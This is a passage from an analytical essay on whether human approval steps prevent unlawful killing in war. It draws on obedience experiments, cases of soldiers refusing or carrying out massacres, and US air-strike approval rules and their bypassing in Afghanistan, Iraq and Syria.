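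Caspar draws larger conclusions in a book, *Just Following Orders* (2024), which combines the experiments with interviews of people who took part in mass killings in Rwanda and Cambodia. In *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* (2025), a review for the legal website Lawfare, the psychologist McCauley reads the book as a revival of Milgram's agentic theory but argues that the experiments do not test that theory. To test it, researchers would have to ask participants how responsible they held the experimenter, which the experiments in the book did not do. The 2018 study comes closer, since its commanders were asked about their own responsibility, but it did not show whether agents blamed them.

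McCauley also worries about demand effects, in which participants work out what a researcher wants and try to provide it. The women in the first study using this method may have obeyed partly to help a young female experimenter get her results. Participants also swapped roles, so those who had just received shocks may have felt entitled to give some back, whereas perpetrators of mass killing do not swap roles with their victims. McCauley notes that the brain must respond somehow to a different situation, so a difference in activity on the scans cannot by itself show that people who deny responsibility are being truthful.

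Later experiments resolve some of this. The civilian men in the 2020 study showed weaker binding under orders, as the women had. In the 2022 study, having been the victim first made no clear difference to the number of shocks people gave or to their ratings of responsibility. McCauley accepts that the timing results support the idea that people feel less responsible for shocks they give under orders, so the dispute is mainly over how much that feeling explains.

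### Whether feeling less responsible leads to more harm

Diffusion of responsibility makes an approval step fail only if feeling less responsible changes what people do. In the 2022 study, commanders with weaker binding ordered more shocks, with a correlation of 0.44. With a sample of 28, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.70, so the link could be anything from trivial to strong. Commanders who rated themselves more responsible ordered fewer shocks.

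Studies of disobedience have found similar results. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, people who felt more responsible refused more often. Caspar, Gishoma and Magalhaes de Saldanha da Gama (2022) found the same among young people born after the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, in *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context*. They tested half of the participants in Rwanda and half in Belgium. In the 2025 study, the officer cadets with stronger binding refused more.

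None of these correlations shows whether the feeling of responsibility or the behaviour came first. People usually rated their responsibility after they had given the shocks, and someone who has just hurt a stranger 50 times for a small payment has a reason to play down their responsibility. Someone who dislikes hurting people might also refuse more often and feel more responsible, without either causing the other.

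In the experiments, changing people's roles did not always affect their feelings and conduct in the same way. Participants responded more strongly to the victim's pain when they commanded a robot, but they ordered no fewer shocks. In the 2018 study, the women whose binding weakened most when they commanded were not the ones who then chose more shocks. The best causal evidence that feeling responsible changes conduct is still the drop in obedience that Meeus and Raaijmakers found when participants expected to be legally liable, but those participants may have feared a lawsuit rather than felt responsible.

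Guilt may matter more than a sense of responsibility in whether people refuse to cause harm. Among the cadets whom Tricoche and colleagues tested, refusing correlated at about 0.3 with feeling responsible in both sessions, at 0.47 and 0.59 with feeling bad about the shocks, and at 0.54 and 0.65 with feeling sorry. These cadets could watch the victim's hand twitch on a screen, whereas an approver working from a target file may see nothing comparable. Showing approvers who is likely to be hit might do more to produce refusals than naming them as the responsible officers.

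## When soldiers have refused to kill unlawfully, and when they have not

Volunteers in laboratory experiments can hurt a stranger only mildly, and they lose little by refusing. Soldiers have received orders to commit mass murder, and court files, interviews and anonymous surveys record how some of them responded. But these records cover famous crimes far better than prevented ones, and witnesses in a murder case have reasons to lie.

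### Whether most soldiers are reluctant to kill

If most soldiers recoil from killing, every person in a chain of command adds some moral resistance to it. The best-known support for the belief that they do comes from S. L. A. Marshall, an American army historian who interviewed infantrymen during the Second World War. According to the magazine American Heritage, Marshall claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than a fifth of the men in any American infantry unit in combat, and often as few as 15 per cent, ever fired at the enemy. Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer who taught psychology at West Point, built on this figure in *On Killing* (1995), arguing that people have a strong inborn resistance to killing other people and that armies later overcame it with more realistic training. He put the firing rate at about 55 per cent in Korea and above 90 per cent in Vietnam.

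Historians no longer trust Marshall's figure. In the 1980s, the military historian Roger Spiller found no sign that Marshall had systematically counted who fired. According to History News Network, Spiller blamed "intellectual sloth" for other historians' readiness to repeat the claim. In American Heritage's *US infantrymen under fire*, a wartime colleague of Marshall's insisted that the two had discussed the question and that many American soldiers were not aggressive, but described the statistics as Marshall's own. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, argues from Canadian experience that it is premature to apply the figure to anyone except the soldiers Marshall studied.

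We could learn little about conscience even from an accurate count of who fired, because soldiers also hold their fire when they can't see a target, are waiting for an order or would give away their position by shooting. Marshall was writing about armed enemies, whom soldiers may lawfully kill. A general dislike of killing would not help an approver tell a lawful strike from an unlawful one, and Grossman himself thought resistance to killing weakens with distance.

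### Reserve Police Battalion 101

On 13 July 1942, Major Wilhelm Trapp told about 500 German reserve policemen, many of them middle-aged, to round up the Jews in the Polish village of Józefów and shoot the women, children and old people. In tears, Trapp offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to the task. The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed what followed in *Ordinary Men* (1992), mainly from statements that the policemen gave to prosecutors in the 1960s. One man stepped forward, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp silenced the captain, and another ten or twelve men then came forward, bringing the total who accepted the offer to between 2 and 3 per cent of the battalion. The battalion killed about 1,500 people that day.

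More men dropped out after the shooting began. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of the men in the firing squads asked for other work or slipped away, and that at least 80 per cent kept shooting. Those who stopped mostly said they were too weak to go on, which avoided accusing their comrades of a crime. The men had very little time to consider Trapp's offer, and anyone who accepted it left a horrible job to his friends. One lieutenant, Heinz Buchmann, had heard about the plan the evening before and refused in advance, and the battalion gave him a different task.

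Trapp, an intermediary, complained about the order and wept over it, but he passed it on. A commander who saw an approver that upset might expect a refusal.

Daniel Goldhagen studied many of the same statements and reached a different conclusion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996). He argued that the men who stayed must have wanted to kill, since Trapp had made it possible to refuse. In his view, they had absorbed a German form of antisemitism that made murdering Jews seem right. Browning gave more weight to conformity, deference to authority and the brutalising effect of a war against a supposedly inferior enemy. According to The New York Review of Books, later research has largely confirmed that ordinary Germans became mass killers, so the dispute is about why they did.

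That dispute resembles the one between Milgram's agentic theory and engaged followership, and it has similar implications for approvers. If Browning is right, more men might have refused if they could have done so privately, without deserting their comrades. Private refusal would have made little difference on Goldhagen's account, because few of the men wanted to refuse. On either account, telling people they may refuse is a weak safeguard.

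### What happened to Germans who refused

Kitterman (1988), in *Those Who Said "No!"*, found no proof in the files of West German war crimes investigations that anyone had died for refusing to take part in killing civilians or Soviet prisoners. The files contained 85 cases in which one or more people had refused. Kitterman was testing a claim many Germans made after the war, that they had obeyed because they would have been killed for refusing.

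In 49 of the cases (58 per cent), the person suffered no negative consequences. Superiors reprimanded or threatened the person in 15 cases, usually without carrying out the threat, and transferred the person in 14. Seven people lost rank or missed promotion. Three went to combat units as punishment, and one of them died in action. By 1995, Kitterman had collected 135 cases and still knew of nobody who had died for refusing, according to the Deseret News article *Not all died for trying to protect Jews*.

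Nikolaus Hornig, a police lieutenant, received the harshest punishment. In November 1941, his commander ordered him to shoot 780 Soviet prisoners. Hornig refused and told his men that the shooting would be a crime. None of them fired, though they sealed off the site. An SS court charged Hornig with undermining his troops' fighting spirit, and he spent about three years in the Buchenwald concentration camp, though he kept his rank and pay. Kitterman concludes that the authorities punished Hornig for teaching his men that they could refuse illegal orders, not for his own refusal.

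Postwar testimony has weaknesses. Some of it came from the refusers, and a man shot on the spot for refusing might have left no trace. But defendants had a strong motive to find such a case, because it would have supported their plea that they had acted under threat. Browning notes that none ever documented one. Most soldiers at the time could not have known this, and a punishment that people wrongly expect can still deter them.

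Officers accounted for 57 of the 85 cases, far more than their share of the German forces. Kitterman thinks they were better at refusing because they understood military law and the chain of command. That is encouraging for approval steps, since approvers are usually officers. But the number of officers may be high partly because prosecutors questioned them more thoroughly.

We cannot tell from the files how often people refused, because nobody counted those who obeyed, but Kitterman describes documented refusals as scarce. Refusals also often failed to save anyone. The SD, the intelligence service of the SS, asked Bernhard Griese, who commanded a police battalion, for men to shoot Jews. Griese forbade his battalion to take part and travelled to headquarters for a written order protecting it from such requests. While he was away, the SD shot the 365 victims itself. In terms of the earlier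 formula, the refusal happened (f) but did not hold (h).

In July 1942, Albert Battel, an army officer in the Polish city of Przemyśl, persuaded his superior to close the bridges to the SS. He and his unit then forced their way into the ghetto and moved between 80 and 100 Jews to the local army headquarters. The two officers eventually had to give up the people they had sheltered.

A refusal occasionally had wider effects. One police major demanded to see a court's judgment against the people he was supposed to execute and asked for a judge and a prosecutor to attend. The incident led to an order that units of his branch, the Schutzpolizei, should not take part in executions. This happened before February 1942, but police battalions went on killing, including in the massacre at Józefów in July 1942.

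### My Lai

On 16 March 1968, about 100 American soldiers from Charlie Company entered My Lai expecting a battle with a Viet Cong battalion. They met no resistance. Over the next few hours they killed 347 people by the US Army's estimate, or 504 by the Vietnamese count.

The order had become less clear as it came down the chain of command. Captain Ernest Medina had briefed the company the evening before. Some soldiers remembered an order to kill everyone in the village, but Medina denied telling them to kill women and children. Lieutenant William Calley, one of Medina's platoon leaders, gave much more direct instructions. He told Private Paul Meadlo to "take care of" a group of villagers, and Meadlo stood guard over them. When Calley came back, he said he had meant for Meadlo to kill them. The two men then shot the villagers, and Meadlo cried as he did it.

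Others refused. James Dursi and Robert Maples, a machine-gunner, would not fire on villagers in an irrigation ditch. Some men made excuses to stay away. Their refusals did not save the people in the ditch, because Calley shot at them himself and had other soldiers who would do the same.

The most effective intervention came from outside the company. Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson was flying a scout helicopter for an aviation unit with crewmen Glenn Andreotta and Lawrence Colburn. They saw dead women and children but no enemy. Thompson landed and challenged Calley, who replied that he was in charge on the ground. Thompson later saw troops from another platoon approaching villagers sheltering in a bunker. He landed between the two groups and told his crew to fire on the American soldiers if they shot at the villagers. He then persuaded other pilots to fly about ten people to safety, and Andreotta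 pulled a living child out of the ditch. When Thompson reported the killings at his base, the news reached the operation's commander, and Medina received an order to stop.

Thompson had no formal say over what Charlie Company did, and the lieutenants he confronted outranked him, but they could not command his aircraft. He had not heard Medina's briefing or spent months in a company that was losing men to mines. He could see much of the village, and he had a radio, an armed crew and a commander of his own to report to. An approver who works in the commander's headquarters and relies on the commander's file has none of these advantages. Even these advantages did not guarantee intervention, since more senior officers also flew over the area that morning and did not stop the massacre.

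Herbert Kelman described authorisation and routine in a 1973 essay, and My Lai was the central example in *Crimes of Obedience* (1989), which he wrote with V. Lee Hamilton. Their account also covers dehumanisation. Soldiers who call villagers by racial slurs and count every corpse as an enemy feel less of the pity that might stop them from killing. Authorisation and routine probably affect an approver more than a rifleman, because an approver's whole job is to process authorised requests.

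Kelman and Hamilton also surveyed 989 Americans in 1971, shortly after a military court convicted Calley of murder. The interviewers asked what people would do if they were soldiers ordered to shoot all the inhabitants of a Vietnamese village suspected of helping the enemy, including old men, women and children. Fifty-one per cent said they would shoot, and 33 per cent said they would refuse. Two-thirds thought most people would shoot, and 58 per cent disapproved of putting Calley on trial.

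Milgram's students, by contrast, had expected hardly anyone to obey fully. Many Americans apparently thought soldiers had a duty to obey orders in war, even orders to carry out a massacre. Kelman and Hamilton found that people who judged orders by their own values were more willing to hold Calley responsible than people who thought mainly about rules or the duties of a role. An army that chooses approvers for their reliability may be choosing the people who take the duties of their role most seriously.

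### What American soldiers in Iraq reported

The US Army first included questions on ethics in its mental health survey of troops in Iraq in 2006. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), an army press release, reports that the survey covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. About 10 per cent said they had needlessly damaged Iraqi property or had hit or kicked a non-combatant. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. The same was true of soldiers who had seen heavy combat and those who screened positive for a mental health problem.

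In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) give a more detailed breakdown of the soldiers' answers, alongside results from one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers they surveyed before and after a training programme.

| Soldiers' answers | All soldiers surveyed, 2006 | Brigade before training | Brigade after training |
|---|---|---|---|
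| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 37% | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Needlessly damaged private property | 13% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Needlessly hit or kicked a non-combatant | 6% | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 41.6% | 64.4% |

The published figures for 2006 are not quite consistent. The 13 per cent who admitted damaging property exceeds the press release's total of about 10 per cent, and the Sun Journal gave a higher share of soldiers who would report a killing. In every version, at least a large minority would not commit to reporting a comrade who had killed an innocent person. If soldiers keep quiet about such killings, an approver may never learn that an earlier approval led to a crime.

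Gale Pollock, the army's acting surgeon general, said in the US Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* that troops who had hostile thoughts had not acted on them, and credited good leadership and training. Many soldiers did restrain themselves, but some told the assessment's survey team that they had mistreated people.

### Whether ethics training changed conduct

The training lasted 60 to 90 minutes and used clips from war films, including the village scenes in *Platoon*. Senior officers taught their immediate subordinates, who then taught their own, so soldiers discussed each scene with the leaders they served under. The brigade held the sessions seven to eight months into a 15-month deployment. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers who answered a survey in August 2007, before the training, with 421 who answered about three months after it.

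After the training, the share of soldiers who had needlessly damaged property fell by nearly two-thirds, and willingness to report comrades rose sharply. The number who had hit or kicked someone fell from 24 to 14, which could be due to chance. Before the training, 34 soldiers said they had witnessed a comrade mistreat a non-combatant and 20 said they had stopped one from doing so. Afterwards, both numbers were 12. Soldiers may have become more willing to step in, but the numbers are small, and those who witnessed mistreatment were not necessarily the ones who stopped it.

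The study had no comparison group of untrained soldiers, and because the surveys were anonymous, they could not follow individuals over time. Warner and colleagues argue that conduct would normally have got worse, because soldiers who had been in Iraq longer reported more misconduct in the army's 2007 survey. But the fighting may have eased, which could explain part of the improvement. The combat questions covered the whole deployment, and 51 per cent of the second group had come under attack or ambush, compared with 50 per cent of the first, even though the second group had been in Iraq about seven months longer. The soldiers had also recently heard from their own leaders which answers were right, although the researchers tried to limit this influence by waiting three months and keeping the surveys anonymous.

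Combat exposure was the strongest predictor of misconduct. The researchers scored it from 0 to 45, and each extra point raised the odds of having damaged property or hit someone by about 7 per cent, after they adjusted for other factors. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside the base scored about 11 points higher than the rest, which would roughly double their odds. Post-traumatic stress no longer predicted such mistreatment once the researchers accounted for combat, though only 28 soldiers in this analysis admitted to any mistreatment. Warner and colleagues did not test anger separately.

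Together with Milgram's results, this result suggests giving the decision to someone who is close to the victim but has not just come under fire. An approver on the ground will often be close to both the victim and the fighting. Live video and access to witnesses might bring an approver at headquarters closer to the victim without the stress of combat.

In *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war*, Bell (2024) also reviewed US Army surveys and concluded that training in international humanitarian law (IHL, or the law of war) can change behaviour as well as attitudes. But none of the conduct questions in Warner and colleagues' table were about killing, and none of this research tested whether trained officers refuse unlawful strikes.

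### Orders from above and pressure from comrades

*The roots of behaviour in war* (Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard, 2004), a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, examined why fighters break the law of war. It combined a literature review with several surveys, including questionnaires for about 100 current or former combatants in each of four countries that had been at war. Most people accepted general principles, such as sparing civilians, but were much less firm about specific dilemmas, such as whether to attack civilians who help the enemy.

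Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard concluded that obedience and group conformity shape conduct more than private morality does. They also found that violations seemed to come more often from tacit permission, or the absence of any order to respect the law, than from direct orders to break it. This limits what an approval step can do. If a patrol kills prisoners because its commander has hinted that nobody will mind, no request reaches an approver, and s is zero.

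They recommended clear orders, training and punishment, and advised the Red Cross to teach the law as binding rules instead of appealing to soldiers' values, which are easier to explain away. This advice drew criticism, including in *Behaviour in war* (2015), which examines the place of moral inquiry and self-identity alongside the law.

The Red Cross later changed its position. Terry and McQuinn's *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018) reported that law influences fighters more when combined with the values behind it than it does alone. Part of the evidence came from research using hypothetical scenarios with 409 members of the Australian army and 1,030 members of the Philippine army. In one scenario, described in The Cove's *Double-edged sword*, a legal assessment and the opinions of unit members influenced Australian officers most when the two agreed. Officers responded to both more than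 enlisted soldiers did. An approver may therefore find it easier to refuse if colleagues voice the same doubts as the lawyer.

Terry and McQuinn also looked for cases in which fighters held back. During a battle for the South Sudanese town of Kodok in April 2017, fighters looted everything except the hospital, where padlocks on wooden doors were still in place afterwards. The Red Cross had asked commanders on all sides to spare the hospital, but it concluded that they also wanted to keep the population from leaving. Their self-interest may have protected the hospital as much as any respect for the law did.

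### What American troops say they would do

In June 2025, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops about unlawful orders (Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso, *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders*, The Conversation, 2025). Only 9 per cent said they would "obey any order". Another 9 per cent did not know, and 2 per cent had no comment. Asked to describe an unlawful order in their own words, 26 per cent mentioned harming civilians, the most common example.

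Fewer said they would disobey specific orders, such as orders to shoot or starve civilians, torture captives or attack a city with a nuclear bomb. The share was between a third and a half, depending on the order. The Red Cross had found the same gap between principle and particular cases in 2004.

The order of the questions clearly affected the answers. When troops were asked about the nuclear bomb first, 69 per cent said they would drop it, compared with 56 per cent when they first had to comment on the duty to disobey unlawful orders. Reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points. A warning on an approval form would be easy to add and could have the same effect, although people may stop noticing a warning that appears on every request.

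These answers describe intentions, and UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders* quotes Carpenter as calling whether troops would really disobey a "murkier question". The survey told respondents what kind of order they were facing, whereas a real order may come with a plausible reason and a colleague waiting for an answer. Many of Milgram's volunteers and many of the men of Battalion 101 carried on despite visible distress. The stated rates of refusal are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. The effect of question order is more useful because it comes from comparing similar groups, but nobody has shown that it lasts beyond the survey.

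Troops also differ in what they count as unlawful. Maurer (2026) warns in *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law* that American military law does not clearly define an unlawful order, which makes it easier for commanders to give one by mistake and for troops to follow it.

### Conditions that helped people refuse

Several people who refused had decided what to do beforehand. Walter Entrich, a German police officer in Ukraine, had often discussed earlier massacres with his superior, and the two had agreed to reject any such order as unlawful. When an SS leader asked Entrich in late 1943 to kill several hundred Jews, he refused and did not give way under pressure. Buchmann had a night to think, while most of his battalion had moments. The American troops who considered unlawful orders before answering were also more willing to refuse. An army could ask its approvers to work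 through such cases in advance and state which requests they would reject.

A superior's protection helped too. Trapp's rebuke to the captain seems to have encouraged the ten or twelve men who followed the first. In Kraków, a police officer who did not want to shoot prisoners telephoned headquarters, and a general told him to reply that his branch was not the SS's hangman. The SS leader who had given the order complained, and within two months the general was moved to Prague. An approver has a better chance of refusing if they can appeal to someone outside the commander's control, but the commander may be able to remove that person as well.

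Many refusers avoided a moral argument. In Kitterman's files, refusers said executions were not their unit's job in 10 cases, requested a transfer or something similar in 13, and explicitly appealed to conscience, religion or morality in only 8. The American troops in 2025 imagined similar methods, such as asking questions or "becoming violently ill". Such excuses make refusal easier, but someone else can still carry out the order. The criminologist Eva Whitehead, whose research Carpenter and Santoso cite, found that refusal works best when it is open and that one person's disobedience gives others courage, an effect that Hornig's case shows a criminal regime has reason to fear.

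Some officers passed an unlawful order to a subordinate instead of refusing it. In October 1941, a German battalion commander on the eastern front told his three company commanders to kill all the Jewish civilians in their areas. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Ordinary Soldiers*, one obeyed immediately and another reportedly refused. The third tried to ignore the order, but when it came again in writing, he told his first sergeant to organise the shootings and withdrew to his office. He had delayed the killings but not prevented them, and he had given the task to someone with less power to object.

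In nearly all these refusals, the refuser knew that the targets were unarmed civilians or prisoners. The cases are therefore much better evidence of how people respond to manifestly unlawful orders than of how an officer would respond to a plausible strike file with only a vague doubt about who is in the building.

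## What happened when approval levels were added, removed or bypassed

Since 2009, the United States has several times changed who must approve an air strike, or what they may approve, during a war. Comparing civilian deaths before and after these changes is the closest thing to a direct test of an approval step. But civilian deaths are only a rough measure of unlawful killing, because the law of war permits some of them if the commander expects them to be proportionate to the military gain. Nobody knows how many of the deaths were unlawful.

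### Tighter limits in Afghanistan, 2009

General Stanley McChrystal took command of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan in June 2009, and on 2 July he restricted its use of air strikes and artillery. He told leaders at every level to "scrutinize and limit" air support against homes and other places where civilians were likely to die, and accepted that this could put his own troops at risk. He believed the force would lose the war if it kept killing the civilians it was there to protect. The published parts of his order gave existing approvers a stronger reason to refuse strikes but did not add a new approver.

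*Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) found that the force killed or wounded about one civilian for every 25 combat incidents beforehand and about one for every 50 afterwards. Insurgents killed or wounded about one for every seven throughout. Their steady rate makes the fall more convincing, because a change in how the force recorded incidents would probably have affected both figures.

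However, the improvement began in late May, before McChrystal had formally taken over and more than a month before his order. Felter and Shapiro attribute it to the command's new emphasis on civilian deaths as a threat to the mission. If they are right, commanders' visible concern about civilian deaths may have mattered more than the written rule. Felter had a stake in the policy because he had led the advisory team that helped explain it to the troops.

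Many soldiers disliked the restrictions. In one case, a platoon of Army Rangers came under fire from a thick-walled compound, and one Ranger was seriously wounded. The platoon asked for a missile from a helicopter overhead, but headquarters refused and told the Rangers to withdraw.

Felter and Shapiro accept that the limits also protected Taliban fighters, and that this probably contributed to a rise in total civilian deaths that year. By their ratios, the force harmed about 0.02 fewer civilians per incident, while insurgents harmed about 0.15 per incident. A rise of only 13 per cent in the harm insurgents caused would therefore have cancelled the gain.

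Restraint may also have protected some troops. In Iraq, a typical incident in which coalition forces harmed civilians led to about two extra insurgent attacks in the district over the next two weeks. A study for the Afghan command found that the effect there lasted 14 weeks. Refusing a strike can therefore protect other soldiers from later attacks, even if it endangers the platoon that asked for it.

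General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in July 2010. He kept the emphasis on avoiding civilian deaths but gave equal weight to protecting troops. He also barred subordinate commanders from adding restrictions, apparently because some had made the rules stricter as they passed them down.

### Looser rules in Afghanistan from 2017

In 2017, the United States relaxed its rules for air strikes in Afghanistan. Jim Mattis, then secretary of defense, told Congress that Taliban fighters no longer had to be near Afghan or American forces before aircraft could attack them. Commanders also often moved authority to approve strikes further down the chain of command, according to a 2021 New York Times series reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*.

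Crawford (2020), in *Afghanistan's Rising Civilian Death Toll Due to Airstrikes, 2017-2020*, blamed the looser rules for an increase in civilian deaths. American and allied air strikes killed 330 per cent more civilians in 2019 than in 2016. The US military in Afghanistan rejected the report as "one-sided", according to Courthouse News.

The bombing grew even faster than civilian deaths. US Air Force figures show that aircraft under American command released 1,337 weapons over Afghanistan in 2016 and 7,423 in 2019, about five and a half times as many. Civilian deaths per weapon fell by about a fifth, so there is no sign that the average strike became more dangerous to civilians.

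Whether the new rules caused the extra deaths depends on why there were more strikes. If the old rules had prevented thousands of strikes, then loosening the rules caused the deaths from those strikes. But the United States was also using bombing to push the Taliban into a peace deal with few American troops on the ground, and it might have found a way to bomb more under the old rules.

### Delegation in Iraq and Syria

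The American-led war against Islamic State (ISIS) began in August 2014 with very senior approvers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gradualism to a Fault* (2021) and the Times series describe how the authority moved down:

| Period | Who could approve a strike that put civilians at significant risk |
|---|---|
| First year of the war | A four-star general at US Central Command in Florida |
| From autumn 2015 | The three-star task force commander, then one-star generals in Baghdad and Erbil |
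| From late 2016 | Colonels in the command posts that directed the strikes |
| From late 2016, in one special operations task force in Syria | In effect, the senior sergeant on shift |

A coalition spokesman called the 2015 change "incremental", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*. Commanders also relaxed the limits on civilian deaths at about the same time. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reports that they had previously accepted expected civilian deaths only in very limited cases but could now accept up to 10 in certain areas, although the riskiest missions still needed White House approval. A rise in civilian deaths after autumn 2015 could therefore be due to the lower rank of the approvers or to the higher limit, which would have applied even if a four-star general had still approved the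 strikes.

Civilian deaths rose. Larry Lewis, the analyst who had traced many Afghan casualties to misidentification, saw the Pentagon's classified figures for Syria and told the Times that the rate of civilian casualties increased every year and was ten times that of similar operations he had tracked in Afghanistan. Airwars, a British monitoring group that collects local reports, estimated that the coalition killed roughly three times as many civilians in Iraq and Syria in 2017 as in 2016. The number of weapons the coalition released rose by less than a third over the same period.

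Deaths per weapon more than doubled, which is a worse record than Afghanistan's. But in 2017 the coalition was fighting for Mosul and Raqqa, two crowded cities that civilians could not easily leave, so bombs would have killed more people there whoever approved them. The rate in Syria had also been rising before commanders delegated authority to colonels, so the delegation cannot explain the whole increase.

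### Talon Anvil and the self-defence rule

The best evidence about bypassing approval comes from Talon Anvil, a secret American unit that picked targets for air strikes in Syria between 2014 and 2019. It belonged to Task Force 9, the special operations task force in the table, and at times had fewer than 20 people. Before an offensive strike, it was supposed to gather intelligence and check for civilians, often by flying a drone over the target for hours. Strikes in self-defence had far fewer restrictions, because troops under attack cannot wait for a long review.

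According to the Times, in early 2017 the unit began to claim self-defence for nearly every strike, even when the target was miles from any fighting. A former member of the task force said the reasoning was that if the unit could hit an enemy on the front line, it could also hit the same kind of target 100 miles away, because that target might one day reach the front. The classified rules included a specific warning against using self-defence to get round the stricter limits. By late 2018, Task Force 9 was claiming self-defence for about 80 per cent of the strikes it called in, according to an Air Force officer who reviewed them.

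If those strikes skipped review, and unlawful strikes were as common among them as among the rest, then s, the chance that an unlawful strike reaches the approver, was about 0.2. Approvers who recognised nine in ten of the unlawful strikes they saw, and refused nine in ten of those, would stop only 16 per cent of all unlawful strikes. The true figure would probably be lower, because a unit has most reason to relabel the strikes that an approver would question.

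Commanders in Qatar and elsewhere sometimes denied the task force permission to strike. Pilots sometimes would not drop bombs on doubtful targets in crowded areas, and some members of Talon Anvil refused to take part in strikes on people who did not seem to be fighting. CIA officers complained to the Pentagon's inspector general. Four current and former officials said they had reported their concerns and that their superiors had ignored them.

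These objections often achieved little because the unit could get round them. A former Air Force intelligence officer said that Talon Anvil pressed analysts to report weapons in drone footage that would justify a strike. If one analyst saw none, the unit asked for another analyst. The first analyst's refusal did not hold, and a low value of h means that this happens often. If the unit could get round half of all refusals this way, the 16 per cent above would fall to 8 per cent.

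The same officer described a strike on the Syrian town of Karama in March 2017. Before dawn, Talon Anvil told the analysts that all civilians had fled and that it wanted to use every weapon on the drone. It bombed a building identified in a tip as a training centre. The analysts then watched women and children stagger out, and counted 23 people dead or severely wounded and 30 lightly wounded. They messaged the unit, which acknowledged the message and went on to the next target. A special operations official told the Times that strikes in the town that day had killed 16 fighters and no civilians.

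Several senior special operations officers denied that the unit was generally reckless. One official said bad strikes were rare and that people who showed poor judgement lost their posts. A former member of the task force, though critical of its methods, said the vast majority of its strikes killed only enemy fighters. Most of the accusations come from anonymous officials, and the records that could confirm or refute them are classified.

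### What a bypass hides from the approver

Task Force 9 also called in the strike at Baghuz, Syria, on 18 March 2019, as ISIS was losing its last territory. An American jet dropped a 500-pound bomb on a crowd by a riverbank, followed by two 2,000-pound bombs on survivors. Central Command later said that 80 people had died, 16 of them fighters and four civilians, and that it could not say whether the other 60 were fighters or civilians.

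The officer who ordered the strike was watching standard-definition video from a drone and saw no civilians. A second drone was sending sharper pictures of the same ground to the air operations centre in Qatar, where staff could see women and children but did not know a strike was coming. Central Command said the task force did not know about the second drone.

A Department of the Army review found no violation of the law of war or the rules of engagement. It concluded that ISIS had launched a real counterattack and that the officer had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the area. Human Rights Watch (2022) objected that the military had apparently counted every adult man among the dead as a fighter.

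Even if the Army is right, skipping review had a practical drawback in this case, because even a conscientious officer could not act on pictures that only people in another country could see. Sending the request through Qatar might have put the officer in touch with those people, but it would have taken time that local allies said they did not have.

### Refusals by allies

Each allied country kept a "red card holder" at the operations centre in Qatar who decided whether its aircraft could attack a target. RAND, an American research organisation, reports that many of these officers asked for more intelligence or declined to approve strikes because their governments would not risk any civilian casualties.

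Some American controllers found this frustrating and tried to direct their requests only to American aircraft, for example by asking for a type of bomb that no other country's aircraft carried. When staff at the operations centre noticed, they arranged for the controllers to learn what each ally would accept. RAND suggests that poor training may explain some of this behaviour. The red card let a country veto only the use of its own aircraft, so a target that the Dutch or the British declined could go to another country's aircraft.

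Planners could also satisfy an ally's rule without reducing the danger. In June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed an ISIS car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The Netherlands would carry out a strike only if it was expected to kill no civilians. American planners who wanted the strike tried different munitions in their model until it predicted zero civilian deaths, even though there were apartment buildings nearby. The explosives in the factory blew up, and as many as 70 people died, many of them from displaced families squatting in the area.

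Waldman and Paradis (2022), in *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making*, propose auditing strikes afterward to deter units from avoiding the normal process. An audit can examine strikes that never reached an approver, and the threat of one reduced the amount of money that went missing from the Indonesian road projects. But the auditors would have to be independent, because in many of the cases the Times examined, the unit that carried out a strike also investigated it.

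### The changes of 2025

In early 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth relaxed limits that the Biden administration had placed on air strikes and commando raids outside recognised war zones. This gave commanders more freedom to choose targets without White House approval. The Pentagon also moved to close its main offices for reducing civilian harm, including the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which studied past mistakes and advised commanders on avoiding new ones.

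Removing the White House from a decision takes away an approver. Cutting specialist staff leaves the required signatures unchanged, but civilians become easier to miss because fewer people have the job of looking for them. That would lower d, the chance of recognising an unlawful strike.

Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths in the 52 days of American bombing in Yemen that began in March 2025, compared with 258 from American action there over the previous 23 years. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of approval, because most of the earlier attacks were occasional drone strikes and raids, while this was a sustained bombing campaign. Two attacks, on a fuel port and on a detention centre holding African migrants, caused many of the deaths in the 2025 campaign. The strike on the school in Minab also came after the staff cuts, but this does not prove that the missing staff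 would have prevented it.

### What senior approvers were screening for

In each of these cases, something else changed along with the approval rules. Commanders delegate authority when they expect heavier fighting, because a few generals can't review hundreds of urgent requests, and heavier fighting kills more civilians whatever the approval rules are. Dividing deaths by the number of weapons used helps account for this, but the result still depends on where the bombs fall. A better comparison would follow two similar units in the same city under different approval rules, but nobody has published one.

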